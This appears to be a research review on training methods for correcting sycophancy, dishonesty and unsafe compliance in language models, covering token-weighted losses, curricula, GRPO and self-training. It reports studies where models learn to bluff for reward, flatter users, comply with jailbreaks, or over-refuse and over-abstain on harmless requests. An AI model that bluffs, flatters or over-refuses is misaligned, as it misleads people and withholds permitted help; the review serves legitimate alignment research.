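On the puzzles, the a = 1 loss lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score for similarity to the correct answers from 44.9 to 10.15, while the ordinary loss raised it to 82.5. Llama 3.1 8B also ended at exactly 10.15 under the a = 1 loss. Two different models are unlikely to reach the same score by chance, so both may have ended up producing the same useless output.

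In other experiments, DFT did worse than ordinary SFT, even in mathematics. Diao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on solutions written by a much larger model. Its mathematics score rose from 43.8 to 66.5 percent with SFT but only to 55.3 with DFT. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, DFT lowered the score from 68.3 to 63.5. In the ProFit experiments, DFT did worse than SFT on Llama 3.1 8B (22.4 against 26.7 percent, averaged over five benchmarks) and slightly worse on OLMo 2 7B. A strong prior in a subject may not be enough for DFT to work well if the demonstrations solve problems in a way the model would not.

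Some of the reported gains also come from avoiding damage that SFT causes. ProFit averaged 52.3 percent on Qwen3-4B-Base, against 41.4 for SFT. More than half of that gap comes from school mathematics problems (GSM8K). SFT cut the model's accuracy on them from 82.5 to 55.4 percent, while ProFit raised it to 87.6. A developer would have good reason to want to avoid such losses.

The incentive may also grow with model size. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on general instructions, the ordinary loss performed better at 3 billion parameters, but the a = 1 loss performed better at 14 billion. If the trend continues, developers of large assistants will be inclined to use such losses on the same kind of data that contains their corrections of behaviour.

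### Which case does a flattering model resemble?

The 40-token frank reply above has an average probability of 78 percent, which is between those of Li and colleagues' two mathematical models. By their measure, it would look like the mathematics case, and the a = 1 loss would be the one to use. Yet the one token that decides whether the reply is frank has a probability of 2 percent, close to that of the puzzles. Because the measure averages over all tokens, it hides the few on which a habit depends.

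The comparison with the puzzles is also imperfect. Those models had no relevant skill, whereas a model that agrees with a professor's false sum can often reject the same sum when nobody endorses it. It needs to learn when to use the skill it has. The generalisation results in the earlier sections suggest that training on easier examples may teach it some of this, so a soft weight like DFT's should do less harm here than it did on the puzzles.

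This is an inference, because no published experiment seems to have trained a sycophantic or over-compliant model under these losses and compared it with ordinary SFT. The nearest evidence comes from the papers that propose the losses. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, ordinary SFT raised accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6 percent, while DFT lowered it to 30.1. *On the Generalization of SFT* concludes that DFT "tends to reinforce the model's existing beliefs". The one-point drop is too small to establish that DFT amplified those beliefs, but the absence of SFT's five-point gain is what we would expect if DFT entrenched the model's factual beliefs.

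Diao and colleagues saw a similar effect during training. Ordinary SFT drove the loss towards zero on tokens where the model was confident, while EAFT hardly changed it. They warn that EAFT would suppress updates meant to override a belief, such as correcting an outdated fact, and would leave a confidently wrong model uncorrected. They also tried dropping the 15 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy. The mathematics score fell to 65.6 percent, compared with 68.3 before training and 69.3 with EAFT. So even in mathematics, the model needs to learn from some of the tokens that contradict its confident predictions.

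### Whose probability sets the weight

DFT, ProFit and EAFT all take their weights from the model in training, so the weights change as it learns. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, worked out where this leads. If each round of DFT reaches its optimum, the new probability of a token is proportional to its old probability times its frequency in the data. After k rounds it is proportional to

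(starting probability) × (frequency in the data)^k.

The data's most common token therefore ends up with all the probability, provided the model gave it some at the start. Hu and colleagues call this sharpening. When they measured it in practice, DFT put nearly all the probability on the top token, while SFT kept a broader spread.

Sharpening destroys variety, but it can complete a correction. If the weights come from a frozen copy of the starting model instead, the target is

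(starting probability) × (frequency in the data),

however long training lasts. Suppose nine in ten demonstrations correct the professor and the model starts at 2 percent.

| Weights from | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model in training (DFT) | 16% | 62% | 94% | 100% |
| A frozen copy | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

With a frozen copy, the correction would need to appear in 98 percent of the demonstrations before the model chose it half the time. If every demonstration corrects the professor, the frozen version also reaches an even chance of giving the correction, but it takes about 240 of the time units used earlier, compared with 57 for DFT and 5 for ordinary SFT.

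This is awkward because frozen weights work better for the usual purposes. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that taking DFT's weights from a frozen copy of the model raised the share of mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in at least one of 16 attempts by almost 15 points. Using a partly fine-tuned model as the reference worked less well. A developer who followed these results when trying to remove a habit would therefore take the weights from a model that still has the habit.

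Wang and colleagues also found a pattern that Hu and colleagues' limit does not predict. They trained Llama 2 7B with DFT on 10,000 medical questions and tracked the probabilities of tokens in held-out answers, grouped by starting probability. The probabilities of the likeliest tokens rose to almost 1, while those of the least likely fell towards zero. The limit treats each prompt separately and assumes that the model sees it repeatedly. In a short run on varied prompts, an unlikely token gets few chances to rise in probability, while likely tokens gain from the first step. So DFT may well complete a correction in theory but leave the model further from it when training stops.

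Their medical data also contradict ProFit's view of improbable tokens. The model's average accuracy was 31.4% before training and 33.4% after ordinary SFT.

| Tokens used for training | Chosen by the model in training | Chosen by a frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| More probable half | 27.3 | 30.6 |
| Less probable half | 33.8 | 35.7 |

Training on the tokens the model already found likely left it worse than no training at all, while training on the unlikely half of the tokens improved it more than training on the full answers. Liu and colleagues had found the opposite on reasoning benchmarks, where training only on unlikely tokens gave worse results than ordinary SFT. A rule for selecting tokens that is tuned on one kind of data can therefore discard the useful tokens in another.

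### Noise or new information

Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that a token can be improbable for at least two reasons. The model may be undecided, in which case the token may be valuable new information, or it may confidently prefer a coherent alternative, in which case the demonstration may be at fault. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) notes that smaller gradients on improbable tokens can hinder learning of new tasks. Yu and colleagues inserted noise tokens into training answers and measured what share of them fell in the tenth of tokens that each method weighted most heavily. The share was 55 percent when entropy set the weights, 40 percent when probability did, and 26 percent with RankTuner.

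Entropy and rank are no better than probability at telling a frank reply to the professor from an annotator's blunder.

SCALE, the method Li, He and colleagues propose, could even undo a correction. It first runs ordinary SFT, then freezes the change that SFT made to the model and learns how strongly to apply it at each token. It can strengthen, weaken or reverse the change, depending on which makes the model more certain. They show that, in a choice between two answers, this favours whichever answer the model already leans towards, right or wrong. If SFT had raised the rate of correcting the professor from 2 to 40 percent, greater certainty would increase flattery, whereas at 60 percent it would reduce it. Developers still have reason to try SCALE, because it averaged 43.6 percent in mathematics on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six points above DFT.

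Hu and colleagues propose a more promising method, which weights each token using a frozen copy of the model that also sees the correct final answer. A token gains weight if it makes that answer more likely. This outperformed both SFT and DFT in mathematics. The method helps when the model finds a token unlikely because it lacks information. A sycophantic model often has the information already, so showing the frozen copy that 1 + 1 is 2 might change little. Hiding the user's opinion from the frozen copy might help more, and would be similar to the consistency training described in a later section.

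### Facts the model does not know

Full weight on improbable targets has a cost of its own, and the best-known evidence concerns facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" Before training, they put each question to the model with ten different sets of worked examples, recording its top answer and 16 random samples each time. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

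- Highly known (24 percent of the facts): the top answer was always right.
- Maybe known (23 percent): the top answer was sometimes right.
- Weakly known (17 percent): only random samples were ever right.
- Unknown (36 percent): no answer was right.

They varied the share of unknown facts in the training data while keeping its size fixed. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of them and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had memorised them all, and it answered other questions worse. A linear formula fitted the results of all the runs well:

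accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the shares of the training data made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned. The next table shows the test accuracy, in percent, of models trained on one group alone.

| Training facts | Stopped at the peak | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 |
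| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 |

The long run on unknown facts hurt accuracy even on test questions that the original model always got right, which fell from 95.6 percent at the peak to 55.8 percent at the end. Removing the unknown facts prevented most of this decline without lowering the peak.

PaLM 2 is long out of date, but later experiments show the same pattern. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on known facts left out of the training data peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed level when the training data contained only known facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on new individuals quickly damaged its knowledge of others, while it learned the new facts more slowly. Mixing in old facts helped only partly. One possible cause, which *Understanding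 New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites from earlier work, is that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

This is good evidence that an agreement filter can make a model more truthful, but not that the strictest filter is best. Training on maybe-known facts improved the model by three points more than training on highly known ones, so the most useful examples were ones the model partly disagreed with.

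It also doesn't bear directly on dishonesty. Gekhman and colleagues counted wrong answers, and a model that places Benedict in Louisiana because it hasn't learned the location is not lying. A filter that reduces invented facts could therefore have no effect on lying.

### Claims the model can judge

Wei and colleagues applied the same kind of filter to sycophancy by removing claims that a model misjudged when no user opinion was given. They filtered 100,000 synthetic examples separately for each model, mixed the remaining examples with ordinary instruction data at a ratio of five to one, and trained for only 1,000 steps.

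They reasoned that an example teaches a model to ignore the user's opinion only if the model has another basis for its answer. If it can't tell whether a claim is true, the correct label will match the user's opinion in some examples and not in others, with no pattern it can detect, and it may learn to answer at random. That would explain why the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically without the filter. A second model of that size also did best with the filter. The filter made no difference to the smallest model, perhaps because that model had passed it largely by guessing. The researchers left the largest model out of this comparison to save computation.

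The training also reduced agreement with users on questions of opinion by 4.7 to 10 percentage points. But Wei and colleagues did not test whether the trained models still accepted correct sums, so some of the near-perfect arithmetic scores might reflect a tendency to reject any sum, correct or not.

Later attempts have had mixed success. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied the approach to SmolLM, a small open model, and cut sycophancy from 24 to 1 percent on a test of 100 true-or-false items. *BrokenMath* (2025) used a harder task, in which the user asks for a proof of a theorem that has been subtly altered to make it false. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on problems selected from a pool of 13,000, with nine-tenths of the selected problems aimed at sycophancy. This reduced how often the model went along with the false theorem only from 55.6 to 51.0 percent.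 A model of that size may often be unable to tell that the theorem is false, in which case being more frank would not help. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) still used Wei and colleagues' filter when it trained a model on synthetic data for comparison with its own method.

Asking a model about a claim twice, once with the user's opinion and once without, separates missing knowledge from a wrong disposition:

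| Without the opinion | With the user's wrong opinion | Likely problem | Treatment of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | None | Little left to teach |
| Right | Wrong | Disposition | Keep at full weight |
| Wrong | Wrong | Knowledge | Drop, or teach the fact separately |

A rule that uses only the probability of the frank reply given the full prompt cannot distinguish the second row from the third. DFT and ProFit would weaken the training signal from both, while ordinary SFT would train strongly on both.

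Gekhman and colleagues' warning applies to the third row. Demonstrations in the second row contain no facts that the model lacks, so there is less reason to expect invented answers from training on them at full weight, though nobody appears to have measured this. The same should hold for correcting lies in the MASK sense, since these contradict a belief the model already has, and for teaching many refusals. A model that can classify a request as harmful, but carries it out when asked, needs no new information to refuse it.

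A demonstration can have both problems. For example, a frank reply might contradict the user and support the point with a statistic the model has never seen. Training on that reply at full weight would teach the model both to disagree and to state figures it cannot check. The developer can avoid this by writing the correction with facts the model already gives when asked neutrally, so that the disagreement is the main part the model was unlikely to produce.

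## Curricula based on confidence or success rate

A well-written correction can also lose influence through timing. A curriculum decides when the model trains on each example, usually starting with the ones it finds easy. In self-paced learning, the model's own loss sets the order. *Self-Paced Multi-Task Clustering* (2018) writes the objective as

minimise Σ vᵢLᵢ − λ Σ vᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i, and vᵢ is 1 if the model trains on that example and 0 if it doesn't. Including an example changes the total by Lᵢ − λ, so the best choice is to include every example with a loss below the threshold λ. Training alternates between choosing examples and updating the model on them. In the standard schedule, which *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes, the threshold starts low and rises until it covers all the data. Co-teaching's schedule ran the other way, from nearly all the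 data down to the easier part.

Suppose the loss threshold starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.5 with each pass through the data, reaching 5 in the tenth and final pass. If the model assigns a frank reply to the professor a probability of 2 percent, the reply has a loss of 3.9. The model first trains on it in the eighth pass, when the threshold reaches 4, and gives it full weight in the last three passes. If the developer stops raising the threshold at 3, the model never trains on it. Even with the full schedule, earlier training on flattery can exclude the frank reply. Flattering replies have low losses, so they enter in the first pass. If seven passes of training on them lower the frank reply's probability to 0.5 percent, its loss rises to 5.3, above the final threshold.

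Whether the first pass includes frank replies depends largely on how the developer measures the loss. The frank reply in the previous section has an average loss of 0.32 over its 40 tokens. A flattering reply that differs only in having a predictable first token has an average loss of 0.22. A threshold on the average would admit both in the first pass.

### Does the order change the final model?

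When a model eventually trains on every example, the order usually matters little. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, 2020) compared thousands of orderings on standard benchmarks and found that random order did as well as the alternatives. Easy-first order helped only when training time was short or the data were noisy. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from easy-first order for language models on arithmetic and logic puzzles, with either supervised training or reinforcement learning. On the longest arithmetic problems, Llama 3.2 1B's score rose from 3 percent to 27 percent with random order and to 28 percent with easy-first order.

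Mordig and colleagues ranked puzzles by their structure, such as the number of reasoning steps. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, also ranked problems by the model's confidence. They fine-tuned three models on the same 20,000 problems, sorted in one test by how predictable each model's own answers were to it. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B did best with easy problems first (65.4 percent, against 62.5 in random order and 60.2 with hard problems first), while Mistral 7B did best with hard problems first (63.1 percent, against 60.4 in random order and 57.8 with easy problems first). With 512 test questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. In the Selective DPO experiments, too, shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them.

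Training order can still affect a single skill. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), one ordering lowered small models' scores by about 14 points on a grammar test of phrases such as "at most three".

The most direct evidence on unsafe compliance favours training on easy examples first. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used DPO to teach refusal to three models whose safety training had been removed. Each training prompt came with a safe and an unsafe answer, and the pair counted as easy if the starting model's own answer was closer in meaning to the safe one. Training therefore began with the examples the model already agreed with. The table shows the share of harmful answers, averaged over the three models and three benchmarks.

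| Training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 84.9% |
| DPO, random order | 23.5% |
| DPO, easy to hard | 19.3% |
| DPO, growing pool of pairs | 13.9% |
| Three stages, growing pool within each | 9.9% |

The third row isolates the effect of order, which is four points. The growing pool also means that the model trains on easy pairs more often. In the staged version, the model trains on the easiest third of the pairs, then the middle third, then the hardest. Each stage uses the model produced by the previous stage as its new reference model. Changing the reference resets every DPO margin to zero and lets the model move further from where it began. Refusals of harmless requests stayed near zero.

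Every pair entered training eventually, so the experiment did not test a threshold that stops training before all the pairs are used. Kumar and colleagues had also used an AI judge to remove bad pairs, which mattered a great deal because 82 percent of the "preferred" answers in one of their two source datasets were unsafe. After this cleaning, the hard pairs were mostly real corrections. A model that has artificially lost its refusals may also relearn them more easily than a model with an ordinary bad habit learns a new behaviour.

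### Groups of sampled answers

In reinforcement learning, curricula now often depend on how frequently the model succeeds. The most common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers each prompt several times, a checker or reward model scores the answers, and each answer gets an advantage,

(score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers to a prompt is honest and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the honest answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. A rare honest answer therefore has a large influence when it appears. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the scores provide no gradient. *DAPO* (2025) drops such prompts and keeps sampling others until the batch is full.

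If the model answers a prompt honestly with probability p, a group of G answers contains both kinds with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G,

as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, point out for safe and unsafe answers. The last column below uses a formula consistent with the costs in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1.

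| Honest answers | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 64 | Average samples until both kinds appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 100 |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 50% | 99% | 100% | 3 |
| 99% | 8% | 47% | 100 |

If a model is honest 1 percent of the time, 92 percent of its groups of eight answers contain no honest answer and so give no signal towards honesty. Larger groups help mainly because they contain more samples. One group of 64 has a 47 percent chance of including at least one honest answer, the same as eight separate groups of eight. If the model never samples an honest answer, training cannot reinforce one, however many groups it uses.

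Dropping a group of sampled answers that are all dishonest loses nothing by itself, because their scores produce no gradient. But if a developer measures success rates before training and permanently removes the prompts the model always fails, the model can't learn from those prompts later, when progress on other prompts might have made honest answers common enough to sample.

DAPO's filter may also distort training on the groups it keeps. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on prompts with low success rates, the filter strengthens the penalty on wrong answers more than the reward for right ones. The model learns to avoid the wrong answers it sampled, but this does not necessarily make the rare right answer much more likely.

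### The case for middling success rates

Selection by success rate filters out prompts at both extremes, so it does not simply favour agreement. In the table above, a prompt the model answers honestly 99 percent of the time is as uninformative as one it answers honestly 1 percent of the time. Removing both concentrates training on behaviour the model can produce but does not yet produce reliably, which describes many corrections.

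*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps only prompts with success rates between 25 and 75 percent. Compared with plain GRPO, this raised average scores on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 for a 7-billion one, and it overtook plain GRPO in fewer than half as many updates. If the same filter were applied to sycophancy, with eight sampled answers per prompt, it would keep a prompt 89 percent of the time if the model corrected the user in 40 percent of its answers, but only about 0.3 percent of the time if the model did so in 1 percent. The filter would therefore rarely train on the prompts where the model is most sycophantic, at least until training on other prompts made it correct the user more often.

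It is still unclear which range of difficulty is best for training, even for ordinary skills. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) reports that moderately harder problems can help, but that even harder ones do not reliably help. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) argues for using the hardest examples when the developer can afford to label only a few. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that DAPO's filter added computation without guaranteeing better results.

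*TaoSR1* (2025), on shopping searches, uses a much wider window of 1 to 99 percent and outperformed GRPO on the full data. It justifies dropping prompts that always fail by saying that the model probably lacks the knowledge to answer them. That reasoning does not hold for a habit such as flattering professors, where the model may have the knowledge and still fail every attempt.

### Honesty that is still being sampled

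*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when training rewards bluffing. In its main task, a model receives facts and rules and must say whether a conclusion follows. When the conclusion does not follow, an honest answer earns a reward of r only if the model also correctly lists everything that does follow. Falsely claiming that the conclusion follows earns b without any check. If the model's lists are correct with probability p, honest answers earn pr on average and bluffs earn b.

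They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. For a group of n answers, the expected push towards honesty on one such prompt is then

(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (pr − b),

where h is the current probability of an honest verdict. At 1 percent honesty, the push is a twenty-fifth of its size at 50 percent. The factor h(1 − h) is the same one that made corrections slow under the a = 1 loss.

When pr started at 95 percent of b, honesty fell in all four runs, in some to below 10 percent. But the model kept making some honest attempts, and training improved its lists until honesty earned more reward than bluffing. Honesty then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent in all four runs. In a control, honest answers earned a random reward with the same initial average, whether or not the list was right. Because this reward did not favour better lists, training did not improve them, and honesty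 collapsed in every run. When pr started at only 80 percent of b, honest attempts nearly disappeared before training could improve the lists, even though the reward depended on whether the list was right. At most 3 percent of verdicts were honest at the end, and the collapse looked permanent.

The collapsed models still represented the truth. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activations before this training, could tell the two kinds of case apart afterwards. The failure was therefore closer to dishonesty than to error. It was also a form of amplification. A reward that favoured bluffing caused it, while the sampling determined whether the model could recover.

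Bottman and Oblomkov's remedy is to reward honesty generously at first and reduce the reward once the model has improved. On a harder version of the task, models trained this way ended 78 to 82 percent honest, compared with 20 to 47 percent for models trained with the lower reward from the start. In a similar test on computer code, the honest verdict on a faulty program was "buggy". When the reward for honesty was too generous, two models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy as well.

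### Supplying the missing answers

A developer can keep sampling until a good answer appears, as *GDEPO* (2026) does up to a set limit. If the model's success rate is 1 percent, that takes about 100 samples per prompt. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) inserts an earlier correct answer into a group of samples that has none, which requires the model to have succeeded at least once. *PVPO* (2025) uses a correct answer from a larger model.

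Hints make the model more likely to produce the answer itself. When every attempt at a mathematics problem fails, *GHPO* (2025) adds part of the solution to the prompt, in one example the first half. *MENTOR* (2026) validates a short hint before adding it. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), adaptive hints doubled first-attempt accuracy on one very hard benchmark, but only from 0.7 to 1.4 percent. Relative gains elsewhere were mostly below 10 percent. A model may also come to depend on the hint, so *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores hints partly by whether the improvement carries over to the question without the hint.

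For unsafe compliance, an instruction to be careful serves as the hint. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave VibeThinker-3B a safety instruction during training and removed it for testing. They used evolution strategies, which add random changes to copies of the model, score the copies and move the weights towards the changes that scored well. Unsafe answers fell from 15.4 to 9.9 percent. A GRPO run with the same instruction ended at 15.2 percent, but it used different training prompts and about a fifth as many sampled answers. Every run included the instruction, so its separate effect is unknown.

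Written demonstrations can show a model a safe answer even when every answer it samples is unsafe. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that half of the eight-answer groups in their initial GRPO runs were entirely unsafe. On difficult prompts, the unsafe answers persisted and became more varied. They attribute this to a term often added to GRPO that rewards variety and still acts when the safety scores cancel out. Their method, Beacon, adds written safe answers to GRPO and changes the rewards and how samples are chosen. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B in percent.

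| Training | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 38.4 | 0.4 |
| GRPO | 27.7 | 30.1 | 2.0 |
| NGRPO, a general fix for uniform groups | 27.1 | 32.3 | 2.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning plus GRPO | 23.2 | 23.2 | 1.6 |
| Beacon | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

GRPO only partly corrected the habit, and repairing the advantages without supplying safe answers worked no better. But the written answers explain only part of Beacon's success. Averaged over three harm benchmarks and the refusal test, the error was 15.5 percent for GRPO, 4.7 percent for Beacon without the written answers and 1.9 percent for the full method. Chen and colleagues also trained the model on only the samples with the largest differences in advantage. On another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, GRPO cut harmful answers on HarmBench from 52 to 19 percent but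 made the model refuse 26 percent of harmless requests.

Training models to admit ignorance can also leave them abstaining too rarely or too often. *Mem-π* (2026) compared two starting rates of abstention in a system that decides whether to supply a memory. When the rate started near 50 percent, it settled within about 100 steps. When it started near zero, it climbed slowly to about 21 percent and never caught up. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a reward of 0.05 for refusing led a search agent trained without prior demonstrations to refuse 99.9 percent of the time. *KARL* (2026) explains that such over-abstention can arise because, in a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, any bonus for abstaining gives abstention a positive advantage.

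GRPO can also reduce sycophancy. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports larger reductions from it than from supervised baselines. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* used GRPO with 64 samples per question and a reward that needed no labels. Sycophancy fell from 23 percent to 4 percent, but training used about 80 times as much compute as supervised training. Because the starting rate was low, most questions probably produced plenty of frank answers to reinforce. None of these experiments tested a success-rate window on sycophancy or started from a model that almost always flatters.

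## Self-training on the model's own outputs

Most of the reinforcement learning described so far used a checker, a reward model or written answers to separate good samples from bad ones. Self-training mostly lacks such an outside check. If the model has a bad habit, the data it produces will show it, and the habit could grow with every round.

### Training each generation on the last

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this worry by planting seven traits in open models and following them through repeated fine-tuning. The traits were sycophancy, misalignment (in the form of reckless financial advice), misanthropy, hopelessness, gloom about NVIDIA's shares, a superstitious optimism they call "lucky" and a mystical tone they call "bliss". The loop has four steps:

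1. Fine-tune the original model on a small set of examples that display the trait. The result is the seed model.
2. Have the seed model answer everyday questions about work, health and practical decisions.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on those answers.
4. Have the new model answer questions, train another fresh copy on its answers, and repeat.

Only text passes from one generation to the next. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait on twelve test questions, using a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplified if any model from the fourth cycle onward scored at least 15 points above the seed model.

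In most runs the trait persisted or faded. When each cycle used 250 or 1,000 sampled answers, bliss stayed roughly constant, and in some runs it lasted for 20 cycles. In a second setting, where base models wrote free-form documents instead of answering questions, the trait grew stronger in 12 of 270 runs, and in two of those the trait was misalignment. Small changes could reverse a result. In one case, the trait grew stronger with 24 seed examples but faded to almost nothing with 26.

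Chance alone would produce some increases. Suppose that each generation exactly reproduces the share of answers with the trait in its training sample. The expected share never changes, but every sample differs a little from its source, and the differences add up. If the share starts at p and each generation trains on n answers, its standard deviation after k generations is

√( p(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − 1/n)^k] ).

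For a trait that starts in half of the answers, this random drift comes to 21 percentage points after six generations of 30 answers each, but only 4 points with 1,000 answers each. The clearest cases of amplification in documents came from runs with 30 samples per cycle, and they disappeared with 50. Chance doesn't fully explain the amplification, however, because hopelessness amplified again in 20 of 30 repeats from the same seed model.

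Roe and colleagues tested sycophancy only in the question-and-answer setting. In a few runs, sycophancy grew and stayed high, and the models praised users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. When the researchers repeated the training from the same seed model, sycophancy grew again in five of 40 runs. When they also retrained the seed model, it grew in none of 40, but this is weak evidence because many of the retrained seed models probably never became sycophantic. Amplifying a trait usually ruined a model's prose in ways any developer would notice, and one model wrote almost nothing but emojis. The sycophantic models fell back on stock praise but stayed fluent.

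So training on its own outputs does not inevitably make a model more extreme. But a trait that lasts for 20 cycles has gone uncorrected through 20 rounds of training. This isn't entrenchment in the strict sense, because the data contained no corrective examples for the method to underweight.

### Preferring the newest model's answers

Preference training gave a different result. In the DPO version of the loop, the better answer in each pair came from the latest model and the worse one from the original model. Training then continued from the latest checkpoint, which also became the new reference model. Lucky and bliss rose from cycle to cycle under a wide range of settings, and in some runs they became extreme. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose. Roe and colleagues did not run this version with sycophancy, although they name it as a likely candidate for the same effect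 because users often prefer agreeable answers.

When every cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly did not grow stronger. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and its score stopped rising after the second cycle. Similarly, in the earlier calculation for repeated selection, flattery keeps rising only if each round starts from the previous round's result.

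Roe and colleagues also fine-tuned a single model on its own documents over repeated cycles, without restarting from the original weights, and found no significant increase in the trait, so carrying the weights forward is not enough to cause amplification. In the DPO runs, the pressure towards the trait came from the labels, which consistently favoured the model with more of it. OLMo 3's preference data worked in much the same way when they favoured the more sycophantic of two models.

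### Rewarding the majority answer

Majority-vote reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own labels. The best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), trains on the very questions the model has to answer. Each step works as follows:

1. The model samples a number of answers to an unlabelled question, typically 64.
2. A program extracts a short label from each answer, such as the final number in a mathematics problem.
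3. The most common label becomes the presumed right answer.
4. Answers with that label get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0.
5. GRPO makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the updated model votes the next time the question comes up.

The vote makes it nearly certain that the more common behaviour is rewarded, even when its majority is modest. If one behaviour appears in 60 percent of the samples and the alternative in 40 percent, the more common one wins about 93 percent of 64-sample votes. The less common one wins about 4 percent, and the rest are ties. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes these chance wins by the less common answer from cases in which the model's most common answer is wrong. Taking more samples per vote makes the chance wins rarer. But if the labels are systematically wrong, the resulting error can remain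 however much data the model trains on.

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) used the method to study unsafe compliance in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They mixed jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, into a set of competition mathematics problems and trained five small chat models on the mixture. There were six jailbreaks for every ten problems. The jailbreaks came from three collections, one of which, the Llama artifacts, targets Llama 3 8B. In a separate experiment, they added 50 ordinary instructions instead of jailbreaks.

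The table shows attack success rates, in percent, before and after training. The first three columns use held-out prompts from the collection the model trained on. The last column uses JailbreakV-28k prompts, which were not in those models' training data.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k added | WildJailbreak added | Llama artifacts added | Ordinary instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 | 27 → 38 |
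| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 | 22 → 25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 | 9 → 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 | 4 → 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 | 1 → 3 |

Training on jailbreaks made most of the models safer. When the researchers trained the same models on mathematics alone, nearly all the rates moved by six points or less, so the jailbreak prompts probably caused most of the large drops. But Llama 3.2 3B's rate on WildJailbreak fell from 35 to 5 percent with mathematics alone, further than it fell with the jailbreaks.

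### Does the dominant behaviour win?

Khattar and colleagues conclude that the method reinforces whichever behaviour dominates on the added prompts. The twelve cases that started below 50 percent fit this rule, since eleven fell and one stayed at 1 percent. The three that started above 50 percent do not fit it well. One rose from 82 to 94 percent, one hardly changed, and Qwen2.5 0.5B fell from 74 percent to zero, although harmful answers had clearly outnumbered safe ones.

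Their explanation for why refusals gain more than harmful answers is that the program used the last token of each answer as its label. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, so their votes count together, while harmful answers end in many different ways and split their votes. Suppose a model refuses in 26 percent of its samples, always with the same ending, and its harmful answers divide evenly among ten endings. Refusals then collect about 17 of the 64 votes and each harmful ending about 5, so refusals get the most votes more than nine times in ten. The method therefore reinforces the most common label, which may not belong to the most common behaviour.

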